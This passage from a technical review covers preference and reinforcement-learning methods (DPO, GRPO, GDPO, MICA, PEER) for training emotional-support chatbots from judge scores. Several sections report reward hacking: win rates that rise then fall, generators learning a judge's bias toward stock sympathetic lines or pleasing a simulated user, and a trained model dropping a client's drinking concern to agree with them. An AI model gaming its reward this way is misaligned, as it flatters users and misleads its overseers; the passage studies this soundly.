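Diverse beam search may be part of the explanation. The judge found 75% of TransESC's single replies coherent but only 44% of its replies from diverse beam search. Wang and colleagues suggest that noise in the outside knowledge TransESC uses could explain the low figure. But the single replies draw on the same knowledge, so the forced variety is a more likely cause. If the search keeps producing strange wording, training may have little effect on the average quality of the ten replies.

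All these pass rates come from the judge that labelled the training replies, so its mistakes affect them too.

### Direct preference optimization

A more common method today is direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It trains on pairs of replies, a preferred one (*y<sub>w</sub>*) and a rejected one (*y<sub>l</sub>*):

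$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{P(y_w \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{P(y_l \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

*P*<sub>ref</sub> is the probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the generator from before this training. The function *σ* maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A larger *β* keeps the generator closer to the frozen copy.

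The formula comes from reinforcement learning. Suppose the aim is to earn a high reward without moving far from the reference model. The best possible generator then multiplies each reply's original probability by *e*<sup>*r*/*β*</sup>, where *r* is the reply's reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Turning this around gives the reward in terms of the probabilities:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a constant for each } x$$

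Comparing two replies to the same message cancels the constant, so training can adjust the generator's probabilities directly, without a separate reward model.

At the start, the generator and its frozen copy are identical, so every pair has a loss of 0.693. If *β* is 0.1, and the preferred reply becomes twice as probable while the rejected one becomes half as probable, the loss falls to 0.626. Muffin's loss is zero for a pair that the generator already ranks correctly by a small margin. DPO measures the change since the start, so it still trains the generator on that pair. The training effect weakens as the pair's loss falls but never reaches zero. Rafailov and colleagues found that the generator could degenerate without this gradual weakening.

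DPO also has no ordinary loss on a reference reply. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) points out that the gap between the two replies can widen even when both become less probable. In the example above, the loss would also be 0.626 if the preferred reply became half as probable and the rejected one an eighth as probable. The lost probability would go to other replies, which the judge may never have scored.

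### Turning facet scores into pairs

DPO trains on pairs of replies in which one is marked as better, so researchers have to turn several facet scores into a single preference. The best-known early dataset with such scores is Cui, Yuan and colleagues' *UltraFeedback* (2023). It has 63,967 prompts, each with four replies from a pool of 17 models. GPT-4 scored every reply from 1 to 5 on following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The developers of the chatbot Zephyr took the highest-scoring reply as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three, according to *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024).

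Cui and colleagues also tested whether scoring the facets separately produces a better reward model. They trained one reward model on the average of the four facet scores and another on a single overall score from GPT-4. Averaged over four sets of human preferences, the first matched people's preferences 71.0% of the time and the second 69.9%. Most of the difference came from one set. GPT-4 also saw all four replies together when it scored the facets, but only one at a time when it gave the overall score, which could explain the difference.

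Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025), in *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, built a similar dataset for counselling, PsychoCounsel-Preference. Four models, chosen at random from a pool of 20, replied to each of 26,483 messages from clients. GPT-4o scored the replies from 1 to 5 on seven facets:

- empathy
- relevance to the client
- clarity
- avoidance of harmful content
- encouragement of self-exploration
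- support for the client's autonomy
- sensitivity to how ready the client is to change.

Zhang and colleagues averaged each reply's seven scores and kept a pair only if the averages differed by at least 1 point. This left 34,329 pairs for training.

That rule excludes every pair in which the replies differ on only one facet, because the largest possible difference on one facet, 4 points, changes the average by only 0.57. A reply with perfect scores on everything except harmful content could therefore never be the rejected reply in a pair with a flawless one. In Muffin, that single failure would determine the label. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the weight of each principle should ideally depend on the case.

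Two therapists checked 200 of the pairs. They agreed with each other on 174, and the dataset's labels matched one therapist on 184 and the other on 170. These are good results, although the required gap had already removed most of the difficult comparisons.

### How large a gap to require

Small gaps are risky because the judge's errors can reverse the order. Suppose its scores have random errors of about 0.9 points, close to what the figures from Badawi and colleagues imply for one model. If those errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the judge will misorder two replies about 35% of the time when they truly differ by half a point, and about 6% of the time when they differ by two points.

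*VA-DPO* (Kim, 2026) tested the effect of the gap directly. The task was to write text with a specified emotional tone, and a small model measured how far each text was from the target. Without a minimum gap, the trained generator's average error was 0.097. A gap of 0.1 reduced it to 0.080, but a gap of 0.5 left so few pairs that the error rose to 0.139, no better than stating the target in the prompt. For a smaller generator with 3 billion parameters, the error was slightly higher with a gap of 0.2 (0.114) than with no gap (0.106). Kim attributes this to the filter removing a larger share of the pairs, because the smaller model produced fewer usable ones.

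The method also lowered relevance, a quality that Kim didn't train for. A separate judge scored the trained generator's replies at 3.11 out of 5 for relevance, compared with 3.68 for the prompted original. The preferred reply in each pair was the one closer to the target emotion, whether or not it stayed on topic.

Recent projects set very different requirements. *LLUMI* (2026) describes a system that helps people write mental health support messages, and *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (2026) presents models trained to reframe how people explain events. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) covers a general-purpose model.

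| Project | Preferred reply | Rejected reply | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LLUMI* | higher average of five human ratings | lower average | any difference |
| *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* | highest score | lowest score | 0.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | higher average of seven facets | lower average | 1 |
| *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* | highest score, if above 6 | lowest score | 2 |

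The minimum gaps aren't directly comparable because the scoring scales may differ. LLM-jp-4's requirement of a score above 6 is useful whatever the gap, because the best of four bad replies is still a bad example. That project also drops a pair if one reply is more than 1.5 times as long as the other, so that the generator doesn't just learn to prefer a certain length. Even with a minimum gap, taking the highest and lowest scores often selects a top reply that the judge has overrated.

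Researchers can also build separate pairs for each facet. *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) does this for the meaning of a spoken reply, its sound and its emotional tone. Each pair still compares whole replies. *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (2026) argues that such a comparison doesn't show which choice of strategy made one reply better, and that a question or suggestion may prove useful only several turns later.

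### Whose mistakes the generator learns from

Muffin's failing replies come from the chatbot in training, whereas the pairs in PsychoCounsel-Preference come from other models. Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches. They first trained Llama3-8B with DPO on their fixed pairs. In a second version, the generator wrote eight new replies per message in every round, and a reward model trained on the dataset picked the best and worst. GPT-4o then compared the results with its own replies:

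| Llama3-8B | Wins, any length | Wins, similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.3% | 18.5% |
| DPO on fixed pairs | 72.9% | 49.3% |
| DPO on its own replies, in rounds | 87.0% | 77.0% |

GPT-4o also supplied the original scores, so some of the gain may reflect its preferences. The therapists agreed with GPT-4o's choice in 82.5% of 200 comparisons and also preferred the trained model overall, but when length was unrestricted, they found the trained model's replies less clear than GPT-4o's. On the fixed pairs, the win rate rose and then fell as training continued, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign of reward hacking.

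*Rolling With Resistance*, which trained models to respond to clients who argue against changing their behaviour, gives a more direct reason to use the generator's own failures. When the rejected replies were scripted failures from another model, the generator learned to tell good replies from bad ones about 80% of the time, but its own replies didn't change. It already avoided most of the scripted mistakes. Training changed its behaviour only when the rejected replies were its own.

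In the same experiments, Qwen3-8B was also trained on pairs that targeted one kind of failure, confrontation. Compared with the original model's replies, its replies won 61% of comparisons on respect for the client's position but only 40% on keeping the goal in view, where 50% means no change. When a client said that five or six beers were spread over a whole evening, the original model replied that this could still be binge drinking. The trained model called the client's remark a good point and dropped the concern. Muffin's skill facet also counts confrontation and warnings as failures, so it could have a similar effect.

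Training against the opposite failure, abandoning the goal in order to please the client, made no clear difference. Qwen3-8B made this mistake in only 8.5% of its own replies, compared with 35% for confrontation, so there was little to correct.

### Revising replies without training

The judge can also improve replies without changing the generator at all. Wang and colleagues tried this with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which wrote each reply after seeing one example conversation. When the judge failed a reply, they told GPT-3.5 which facet was at fault and had it write a new version. They allowed at most two revisions. The table shows the percentage of replies that passed:

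| Facet | Original | Up to one revision | Up to two revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 92.2 | 99.2 | 99.7 |
| Skill | 84.0 | 92.5 | 97.0 |
| Coherence | 91.3 | 93.8 | 95.6 |
| All three | 75.57 | 88.27 | 93.65 |

Even without revision, GPT-3.5's replies passed more often than single replies from any of the five smaller chatbots after Muffin's training. Revision also uses the separate verdicts on each facet, which Muffin's training discards.

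Some of the improvement comes from the procedure itself, which keeps every reply that passes and retries the rest. About half of the failing replies passed after one revision (12.7 of 24.4 points). Wang and colleagues didn't test how many would have passed if GPT-3.5 had tried again without the feedback on facets, so it isn't clear how much that feedback helped.

The human ratings are better evidence that revision improved the replies. Four people compared 50 pairs in which the original and revised replies differed. They preferred the revised reply in 62% of cases and the original in 8%, with 30% ties. Their agreement was only fair, with a kappa of 0.32. Since the judge sent back about a quarter of all replies, these rates would mean that revision improved roughly 15% of the total and made 2% worse.

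Revision works with models whose parameters can't be accessed, but the judge has to check every reply before the person sees it, which adds cost and delay. A good instruction may be a cheaper alternative. In *Rolling With Resistance*, when Qwen3-8B was told how to handle a resistant client, its replies won 81% of comparisons on respect for the client's position and 45% on keeping the goal in view, both higher than with DPO.

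Revisions can also supply training data. *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems* (2025) describes a DPO dataset in which the rejected replies are doctors' original answers and the preferred replies are the same answers rewritten to be more soothing. One advantage is that both replies in a pair address the same medical question. But the rejected replies contain the doctors' mistakes, which the generator may rarely make.

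## Using the scores in reinforcement learning

Muffin uses its judge only before training starts, whereas reinforcement learning uses a judge throughout. The generator writes replies, the judge scores them, training adjusts the generator, and the adjusted generator writes the next batch. This lets the generator learn from mistakes that it only begins to make partway through training, but the judge also keeps scoring text on which nobody has checked its judgments. Even one of the smaller experiments below produced 16,000 answers (32 at each of 500 steps), while the direct check of Muffin's final verdict covered 200 replies.

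### How GRPO works

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, comes from a 2024 paper on mathematics, *DeepSeekMath*. Older methods such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) train a second network to predict the reward, and favour replies that beat the prediction. GRPO needs no such network, because it compares several replies to the same message:

1. The generator writes a group of *G* replies, choosing words at random according to its own probabilities.
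2. The judge scores each reply, and some rule turns the facet scores into an aggregated reward, *R<sub>j</sub>* for reply *j*.
3. Each reply gets an advantage, which measures how far its reward lies above or below the group's average:

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

4. Training makes every word of a reply more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The size of the advantage sets the strength of the push.

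To prevent sudden changes, GRPO limits how far one batch of replies can move the generator. For each word, training maximises

$$\min\bigl(s A_j,\; \text{clip}(s,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_j\bigr)$$

where *s* is the word's new probability divided by its old one, and the clip function holds *s* within the stated range. Suppose *ε* is 0.2 and a word had a probability of 0.30. In a reply with a positive advantage, the push stops once the word reaches 0.36. In a reply with a negative advantage, it stops at 0.24.

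All the words in a reply share one advantage, so if a reply opens with real sympathy and ends with unwanted advice, training makes both parts more probable or both less probable.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify the judge's noise. Four replies with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 get advantages of 1.5, -0.5, -0.5 and -0.5, and so do four replies with rewards of 4.1, 4.0, 4.0 and 4.0. GRPO therefore gives a difference of 0.1 on a five-point scale the same weight as the difference between a pass and a fail, even though 0.1 is far below the typical error of the judges that Badawi and colleagues tested.

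### Three ways to reward the same four replies

Suppose a judge marks four replies as passing (1) or failing (0) on empathy, skill and coherence, in that order. The table shows the advantages under three methods.

| Reply | Marks | All must pass | Sum, then normalise | Normalise each facet, then sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1, 1, 1 | 1.50 | 1.31 | 2.37 |
| Incoherent | 1, 1, 0 | -0.50 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
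| Pushy and incoherent | 1, 0, 0 | -0.50 | -0.78 | -1.37 |
| Pushy and incoherent | 1, 0, 0 | -0.50 | -0.78 | -1.37 |

Under the all-must-pass rule, the generator learns only to write more replies like the good one. Training makes the tactful but incoherent reply less probable, and penalizes it as strongly as the two replies that are also pushy.

Summing the marks first gives totals of 3, 2, 1 and 1. Training now rewards tact even without coherence, but it also makes the generator more likely to write the incoherent reply, because that reply's total is above the group's average. PERM and CARE also combine the facets into one number before comparing replies.

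Normalising the facets before adding them up gives more credit for a rarer success. Only one reply is coherent, so it gets 1.5 points for coherence. Two replies pass for skill, so each gets 0.87. The good reply passes both and gets 2.37 in total. The other skilful reply loses 0.5 for incoherence, but its total is still positive, at 0.37, so it also becomes more probable.

The larger numbers in the last column exaggerate the difference between the methods. If we rescaled them to the same spread as the sums, they would be 1.33, 0.21, -0.77 and -0.77, almost the same as before. Normalising each facet changes little within this group. It mainly gives the whole group more influence relative to other groups in the batch.

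None of the methods teaches anything about empathy here, because all four replies pass. The same would be true if all four had failed.

### GDPO and the information that GRPO loses

The method in the last column is GDPO, which Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) proposed after finding that GRPO often treats different results as identical. For example, when two replies are scored on two facets and one fails both while the other passes one, GRPO gives them advantages of -0.71 and 0.71. The advantages are the same if the better reply passes both facets, so the generator learns which reply was better but not by how much.

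GDPO calculates a separate advantage for each facet and adds them up:

$$A_j = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{r_{k,j} - \text{mean}(r_{k,1}, \dots, r_{k,G})}{\text{std}(r_{k,1}, \dots, r_{k,G})}$$

Here *r<sub>k,j</sub>* is the score of reply *j* on facet *k*. Passing one more facet than the other reply now gives an advantage of 0.71, and passing two more gives 1.41. GDPO then normalises these advantages again across the batch, so that adding facets doesn't make the updates larger.

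Liu, Dong and colleagues also argue that GDPO can separate replies with equal total scores, but their example doesn't show this. In it, two replies pass only one facet and a third passes only the other. GRPO gives all three replies zero advantage, and so does GDPO with equal weights, because the advantages from the two facets cancel. With three facets they needn't cancel. If two of four replies pass only for empathy, one only for skill and one only for coherence, GDPO gives -0.13 to the empathetic replies and 0.13 to the others. It favours the rarer success, which may not be the one the person needs.

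A simpler remedy is to skip dividing by the standard deviation, so that the two-reply example gives 0.5 and 1.0. Liu, Dong and colleagues tried this on tool calling, where a model must choose software functions and fill in their inputs in a required format. The model learned to choose functions but never learned the format. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 32.8% for accuracy and 80.7% for format with GDPO, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO.

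On mathematics, the two rewards were for correct answers and for staying under a length limit. GDPO and GRPO differed most on AIME, a set of competition problems, where a 1.5-billion-parameter model got 29.4% right after GDPO and 23.1% after GRPO. It had scored 29.8% before training, so GDPO made its answers much shorter with little loss of accuracy.

Changing the reward helped a 7-billion-parameter model more than changing the method did. GDPO raised its AIME accuracy from 50.2% with GRPO to 53.1%. Counting the length reward only when the answer was correct raised it further, to 57.7%. Lowering the weight on the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on length. An equivalent condition for emotional support would be to count the empathy reward only when the reply is coherent. This would stop rewarding irrelevant sympathy, but a coherent reply wrongly judged incoherent would also lose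 its empathy reward.

Later papers compared GDPO with GRPO while testing their own methods. *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (Zheng, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) and *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison on tool calling. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) and a paper by Yamashita and colleagues made it on programming. Scores are out of 100 and aren't comparable between rows.

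| Comparison | Task | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Tool calling, two rewards | 48.5 | 50.4 |
| Olaleye and colleagues | Tool calling, two rewards | 47.9 | 47.4 |
| Olaleye and colleagues | Tool calling, three rewards | 39.7 | 44.6 |
| Olaleye and colleagues | Tool calling, four rewards | 51.9 | 51.6 |
| Hu and colleagues | Programming, 1.5-billion model | 35.6 | 35.4 |
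| Hu and colleagues | Programming, 7-billion model | 47.3 | 48.9 |
| Yamashita and colleagues | Programming, 0.6-billion model | 42.5 | 36.5 |
| Yamashita and colleagues | Programming, 4-billion model | 66.6 | 66.6 |

GDPO's advantage looks much less reliable here than in the original paper. Even the gain with three rewards is doubtful, because GRPO's results in that test had a standard deviation of 7.6 points between runs. The clearest benefit is in Zheng and colleagues' format results, which rose from 81.0% to 97.1%. GDPO may be most useful for a requirement that GRPO would neglect.

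### When facets overlap

GDPO still adds the facets together, so anything that affects two of them counts twice. Muffin's facets overlap in this way, since sympathy helps a reply on both empathy and skill. Olaleye and colleagues try to remove the double counting with a method called WAS-PO. It normalises each score across the batch, estimates how strongly the scores correlate, and replaces the chosen weights *w* with

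$$v = \Sigma^{-1/2} w$$

where *Σ* is the table of correlations between facets. Suppose empathy has a weight of 1 and skill a weight of 0.5. If their scores have a correlation of 0.6, the new weights are 0.99 and 0.20, because empathy already accounts for much of what skill measures. At a correlation of 0.9, they are 1.33 and -0.25. The generator would then earn more by being *less* skilful at the same level of empathy.

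For two facets with weights *a* and *b*, the smaller weight turns negative once the correlation exceeds 2*ab*/(*a*² + *b*²), which is 0.8 in this example. This happened in one of Olaleye and colleagues' experiments. They rewarded correct mathematical answers, and also rewarded correct answers in the right format, with less weight. The two rewards initially had a correlation of about 0.98. During training, the format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while accuracy kept rising. If the two weights are equal, the correction multiplies both by the same number, which has no effect after batch scaling.

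With three rewards for tool calling, WAS-PO reached a higher training reward than GDPO in all seven runs, but its accuracy on new problems was slightly lower (43.8% versus 44.6%). With four rewards, its accuracy was about three points lower. Olaleye and colleagues advise against using WAS-PO to improve accuracy on new problems.

It is also unclear whether overlap needs correcting. If an empathetic reply is usually skilful as well, the designer may have intended to count both. The correlation may instead come from a halo effect in the judge, and the correction cannot distinguish these two causes.

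CorrGRPO also uses correlations, but for a different purpose. In GRPO, a facet with a wide range of scores can dominate the standard deviation by which training divides. Hu and colleagues replace that standard deviation with the square root of the sum of all the correlations between facets, including each facet's correlation of 1 with itself:

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R)}{\sqrt{\sum_{k} \sum_{l} \rho_{kl}}}$$

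Here *ρ<sub>kl</sub>* is the correlation between facets *k* and *l* within the group. A facet on which all the replies have the same score is excluded. For the four replies above, the advantages become 0.70, 0.14, -0.42 and -0.42. These are GRPO's advantages multiplied by 0.54, so the method changes the group's weight in training but not how its replies compare with each other.

CorrGRPO still loses the information that GDPO was designed to keep. In the two-reply example, it gives the better reply an advantage of 0.5 whether that reply passes one or two more facets than the other. A facet with a wide range of scores also dominates the total reward, so researchers still have to put the facets on similar scales.

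In tests by Hu and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51.5% on four programming benchmarks when trained with CorrGRPO, compared with 48.9% with GDPO and 47.3% with GRPO. They also report gains in tool calling and in resisting malicious instructions hidden in tool results.

### When a facet rarely separates the replies

A facet contributes nothing to a group in which every reply gets the same score for it. For a pass-or-fail facet with a pass rate of *p*, and replies that pass or fail independently, the chance that a group of *G* contains both results is

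$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

Muffin's judge failed about 20% of one chatbot's replies on empathy and 9% on skill. At those rates, 59% of groups of four replies would contain different empathy scores, but only 31% would contain different skill scores, so skill would have about half as many chances to influence the generator. In groups of 16, the figures would be 97% and 78%. Larger groups therefore reduce the imbalance, but the generator has to write more replies to each message.

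Zheng and colleagues correct for the imbalance by increasing the weight of facets that seldom separate the replies. Their method, DARA, multiplies each facet's advantages by

$$w_k = \sqrt{\frac{\pi_{\max}}{\pi_k}}$$

up to a set maximum. Here *π<sub>k</sub>* is the share of groups in which facet *k* separates the replies, and *π*<sub>max</sub> is the largest such share for any facet. In the example, skill would get a weight of about 1.4 and empathy a weight of 1.

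DARA mainly speeds up training. In tool calling, the format reward reached 0.8 after 14 or 15 steps, compared with 19 for GDPO and 34 for GRPO. In mathematics, models learned to stay within the length limit in up to 65% fewer steps than with GDPO. Final accuracy in tool calling was similar to GDPO's. On the smaller model, the two versions of DARA scored 50.6% and 51.2%, and GDPO scored 50.4%.

The main version strengthens only positive advantages, which suits a task where success is rare. In emotional support conversations, researchers may care more about rare failures, such as a harmful suggestion. If one of four replies makes such a suggestion, its advantage on that facet is -1.5 and the others each get 0.5. The main version would increase the 0.5s and leave the -1.5 unchanged, so the version that strengthens both positive and negative advantages seems a better choice. But if rare flags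 are often false alarms, either version gives those mistakes more influence.

Zheng and colleagues list several other methods from 2026 that adjust the weights. DVAO adjusts them according to how much each facet's score varies within a group, and SA-MRPO according to how far each score is from its maximum. RVPO emphasises a reply's lowest scores, much as the minimum rule does.

### Ranking without a sum

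Pareto rankings avoid weights altogether. In the four-reply example, the good reply beats the other three, the tactful but incoherent one beats both pushy ones, and the pushy ones have no order between them. Yamashita and colleagues train the generator to make this whole set of comparisons more probable:

$$P = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+e^{s_3}+e^{s_4}} \cdot \frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+e^{s_3}+e^{s_4}}$$

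As before, each *s* measures how much more probable the reply has become than under the reference model. At the start, all four values of *s* are equal and *P* is 1/12. The pushes on the replies are then proportional to 0.75, 0.42, -0.58 and -0.58. The facets don't conflict in this group, so the order is the same as with a sum.

The comparisons alone didn't account for the method's results. On short programming problems, a 0.6-billion-parameter model passed every test in 44.7% of cases after training with the formula above. When Yamashita and colleagues instead used the same comparisons to set the advantages in GRPO's update, the figure was 40.5%, below the 42.5% for ordinary GRPO trained on the share of tests passed.

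### The final mood of a simulated user

The papers on GDPO, WAS-PO, CorrGRPO, DARA and Pareto rankings do not test their methods on emotional support conversations, although the CorrGRPO paper does test on dialogues in which a model uses software tools. Their rewards come mostly from software checks, which make far fewer mistakes than a judge of empathy. Researchers using reinforcement learning on support conversations have concentrated on a different problem, which is that the benefit of a good reply may only appear several turns later.

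*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) has the generator talk to a user simulated by the language model DeepSeek-V3 and bases the reward on the user's mood at the end. Each simulated user has a personality, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After every reply, DeepSeek-V3 reasons about how the user would feel, updates a mood score between 0 and 100, and writes the user's next message. The conversation ends when the user's emotional goal is met, when the mood score falls to zero or after ten turns. The final score, divided by 100, is the reward for the whole conversation.

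The team calls this reward "verifiable" because the simulator follows fixed reasoning steps to derive each change in mood. These steps make a score easier to trace, but it can't be checked against a correct answer the way a solution to a mathematics problem can.

PPO training on 500 scenarios raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on the Sentient Benchmark from 13.3 to 79.2. The benchmark uses the same kind of simulated user as the training, and the score is the user's average final mood. The share of conversations that ended with a mood below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 82.4. DeepSeek-V3 also played the users in this test by default, so a model that had learned to please that simulator would do well on it.

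The best result required the generator to write out its thoughts before each reply. Without written thoughts, PPO reached 61.7, and Wang, Ma and colleagues found that models tended to settle on safe phrases such as "I'm here for you". GRPO reached 68.3 without written thoughts and 72.0 with them. The paper concludes that PPO may have a higher ceiling, but GRPO scored higher on the 30 test scenarios used to track progress, with 83.8 to PPO's 79.7.

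Training with a more demanding simulated user gave worse results. This user accepted 33% of the supporter's strategies, compared with 52% for the standard version, and expressed less of what it felt and needed. Generators trained with it scored 66.4 with written thoughts and only 19.8 without. They also did worse when tested with the demanding user, scoring 44.7 with written thoughts, compared with 59.6 for the generator trained with the standard user. The team suggests that an overly strict or reserved user gives a weak generator too little feedback to learn from.

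Training also shifted the generator's focus from solutions toward empathy. On a scale from -5 (solutions) to +5 (empathy), it moved from below zero to about +4. Its advice became more effective but remained rare. A single mood score doesn't show whether this is the right balance. Someone who asks what to think about instead of beer needs a suggestion, but with this reward the generator learns to give one only if doing so improves the simulated user's mood.

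### Rewarding progress at each turn

A reward for the final mood gives every reply in a conversation the same credit. If nine replies help and one sets the person back, training makes all ten more probable or all ten less probable. GRPO can't easily compare individual replies across conversations, because they answer different messages after the first turn. The simulated user responds to each first reply differently, and the conversations diverge from there.

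MICA, by Zhang and colleagues, gives each reply its own reward. The judge keeps track of how much cognitive, affective and proactive empathy the user still needs (*x*, *y* and *z*), and calculates the distance from having all three needs met:

$$\phi = \sqrt{x^2 + y^2 + z^2}$$

The reward is the reduction in this distance since the last turn. Suppose the remaining needs are 2, 3 and 6, which gives a distance of 7. A reply that reduces the largest need from 6 to 4 earns a reward of about 1.6, while one that reduces the smallest from 2 to 0 earns about 0.3. The formula still combines three facets into one number, but it automatically gives the most weight to the facet with the greatest unmet need.

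Rewarding the remaining distance itself would be misleading, because a poor reply late in a successful conversation would score well thanks to earlier progress, and a good reply to someone in a terrible state would score badly.

Some useful replies bring no immediate progress. A question may earn nothing now but make a much better reply possible on the next turn. MICA therefore also calculates a return, which adds later rewards at a 5% discount per turn:

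$$R_t = r_t + 0.95\, r_{t+1} + 0.95^2\, r_{t+2} + \dots$$

If the question earns 0 and the next reply earns 2, the question's return is 1.9, ignoring later turns.

For each scenario, the generator holds four conversations. MICA compares a reply's return with the returns at the same turn in the other conversations, because returns depend heavily on the turn number. It compares the reply's immediate reward with the rewards for all turns in all four conversations, then averages the two results to get the final advantage. The same-turn comparison is approximate because the replies respond to different messages, so a reply can gain or lose credit because of how the conversation went before it.

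Zhang and colleagues tested the parts of this design on the *EMPA* benchmark:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7 | 13.3 | 68.9 |
| GRPO on total progress | 28.2 | 33.7 | 73.6 |
| Reward for each turn, compared across the batch | 50.3 | 36.9 | 78.3 |
| MICA | 58.2 | 41.5 | 84.2 |

For Qwen2.5-7B, most of the improvement over GRPO came from rewarding each turn. For the other two models, MICA's way of comparing replies contributed at least as much. The gains were much smaller outside the kind of conversation used in training. On EQ-Bench, training raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 54.5 to 55.8.

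Because the judge scores every turn, one pass through the 727 training scenarios can require more than 43,000 verdicts, with four conversations per scenario and up to 15 turns in each. Zhang and colleagues repeated the training with two other judges, MiniMax-M2.5 and GLM-4.7, and the final *EMPA* scores differed by at most 2.7 points. The judges gave different absolute scores but largely agreed on the direction of change. This suggests that the choice between capable judges matters little, but it doesn't rule out errors that all three share, and none of them was a deliberately weak judge.

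### Scoring the reasoning and the reply together

A generator can misread someone's situation and still produce an acceptable reply, so *PEER* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) rewards the reasoning as well as the reply. Before replying, its generator, Qwen3-VL-8B, writes out three steps in which it analyses the conversation so far, infers the person's emotional state from the text and sometimes a photograph of their face, and chooses a support strategy.

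A single judge marks the three reasoning steps and then the reply. This produced fewer contradictions than using separate judges, where the reasoning judge could approve a plan to comfort the person while the reply judge gave full marks to practical advice. The single judge gives 0.5 points for each correct step and 0.5 if the reply is at least as good as a reference reply. The output earns another point if it includes every required part.

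The reply, the only part the person sees, accounts for half a point out of three. Once the generator always includes every part, every output in a group earns the format point, so that point no longer affects GRPO's advantages. Reasoning accounts for three quarters of the remaining reward.

The judge for these steps is fine-tuned from the same 8-billion-parameter model as the generator. On test data, it caught 67% of mistaken analyses, 43% of mistaken strategies and only 30% of mistaken emotional inferences. When judging the reply, it chose the correct verdict out of four 62% of the time. Much of the reward therefore comes from the strategy and emotional inference checks, which miss most errors.

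Training also made the replies repetitive, so the team reduces the reward for similar ones:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{R}{(1 + \tau h)(1 + \tau g)}$$

Here *h* is the reply's average similarity to earlier messages, *g* is its similarity to the other replies in the group, and *τ* is close to 0 for short replies and close to 1 for longer ones. If *τ* is 1, a reply with a reward of 2.5 and similarities of 0.4 and 0.8 ends up with 0.99. A less accurate but more distinctive reply, with a reward of 2.0 and both similarities at 0.3, ends up with 1.18, which is higher.

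The table shows results on SAGE, which uses simulated users as *RLVER* does, and on the diversity and safety measures of another benchmark, ESC-Eval.

| Version | Final mood (SAGE) | Failed conversations | Diversity | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.5 | 16.5% | 77.4 | 98.8 |
| Fine-tuned on examples | 26.0 | 47.5% | 62.6 | 87.5 |
| Then GRPO | 73.5 | 13.5% | 67.9 | 96.3 |
| GRPO with the repetition penalty | 85.1 | 4.5% | 78.5 | 91.6 |

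Comparing against the fine-tuned version exaggerates the benefit of reinforcement learning, because fine-tuning on examples had badly damaged the model. GRPO without the repetition penalty did little more than restore the model's original score. Most of the improvement over the untrained model came with the penalty, which also lowered safety by nearly five points. The reward has no separate term for safety, so it doesn't directly discourage distinctive replies that are less safe.

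## What happens when the judge is weak

A judge can make many errors and still be useful for training, as long as the errors follow no pattern. Errors with a pattern do more damage, because the generator can learn the pattern.

### Why training collects the bias

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split a judge's score into three parts:

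$$J(x, y) = r_{\text{true}}(x, y) + B(y) + \epsilon$$

Here *r*<sub>true</sub> is the reply's real quality, *B* is the judge's regular bias, and *ε* is random error. In real training, only the total is visible.

Suppose a generator writes eight replies to each message, and four of them start with a stock sympathetic line. The line adds nothing to the reply's quality, but the judge gives an extra 0.5 points for it. The judge also makes random errors of about 0.9 points. In about 22% of these groups of eight, the errors outweigh the bonus and the stock replies get the lower average. Over 100 groups, the random errors mostly cancel, and the stock replies lead by an average of 0.5 points, give or take 0.06.

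GRPO makes many small adjustments, so the judge's random errors average out while its bias toward the stock line accumulates. Once all eight replies open with that line, the bonus no longer affects the advantages, but the generator keeps using the line. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) makes the general point that strong enough optimization leads models to systematically exploit small flaws in a score.

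### Random errors, regular errors and missing facets

Random errors alone slow training down without reversing it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for this case. If a reply's score is *s* points above average, its expected real advantage is

$$s \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(\text{quality})}{\text{Var}(\text{quality}) + \text{Var}(\text{error})}$$

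If real quality varies by about 1 point and the judge's errors by 0.9, the fraction of a reply's scored advantage that is real is 0.55, so a reply scored 2 points above average is about 1.1 points better. A noisier judge makes this fraction smaller but never negative. This estimate assumes that the errors are independent of quality and that both follow a bell curve. Scoring each reply several times and averaging the scores reduces this kind of error.

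Averaging a judge's scores doesn't help with consistent errors. A judge that overrates stock sympathy will do so every time, and more training on those scores makes the problem worse.

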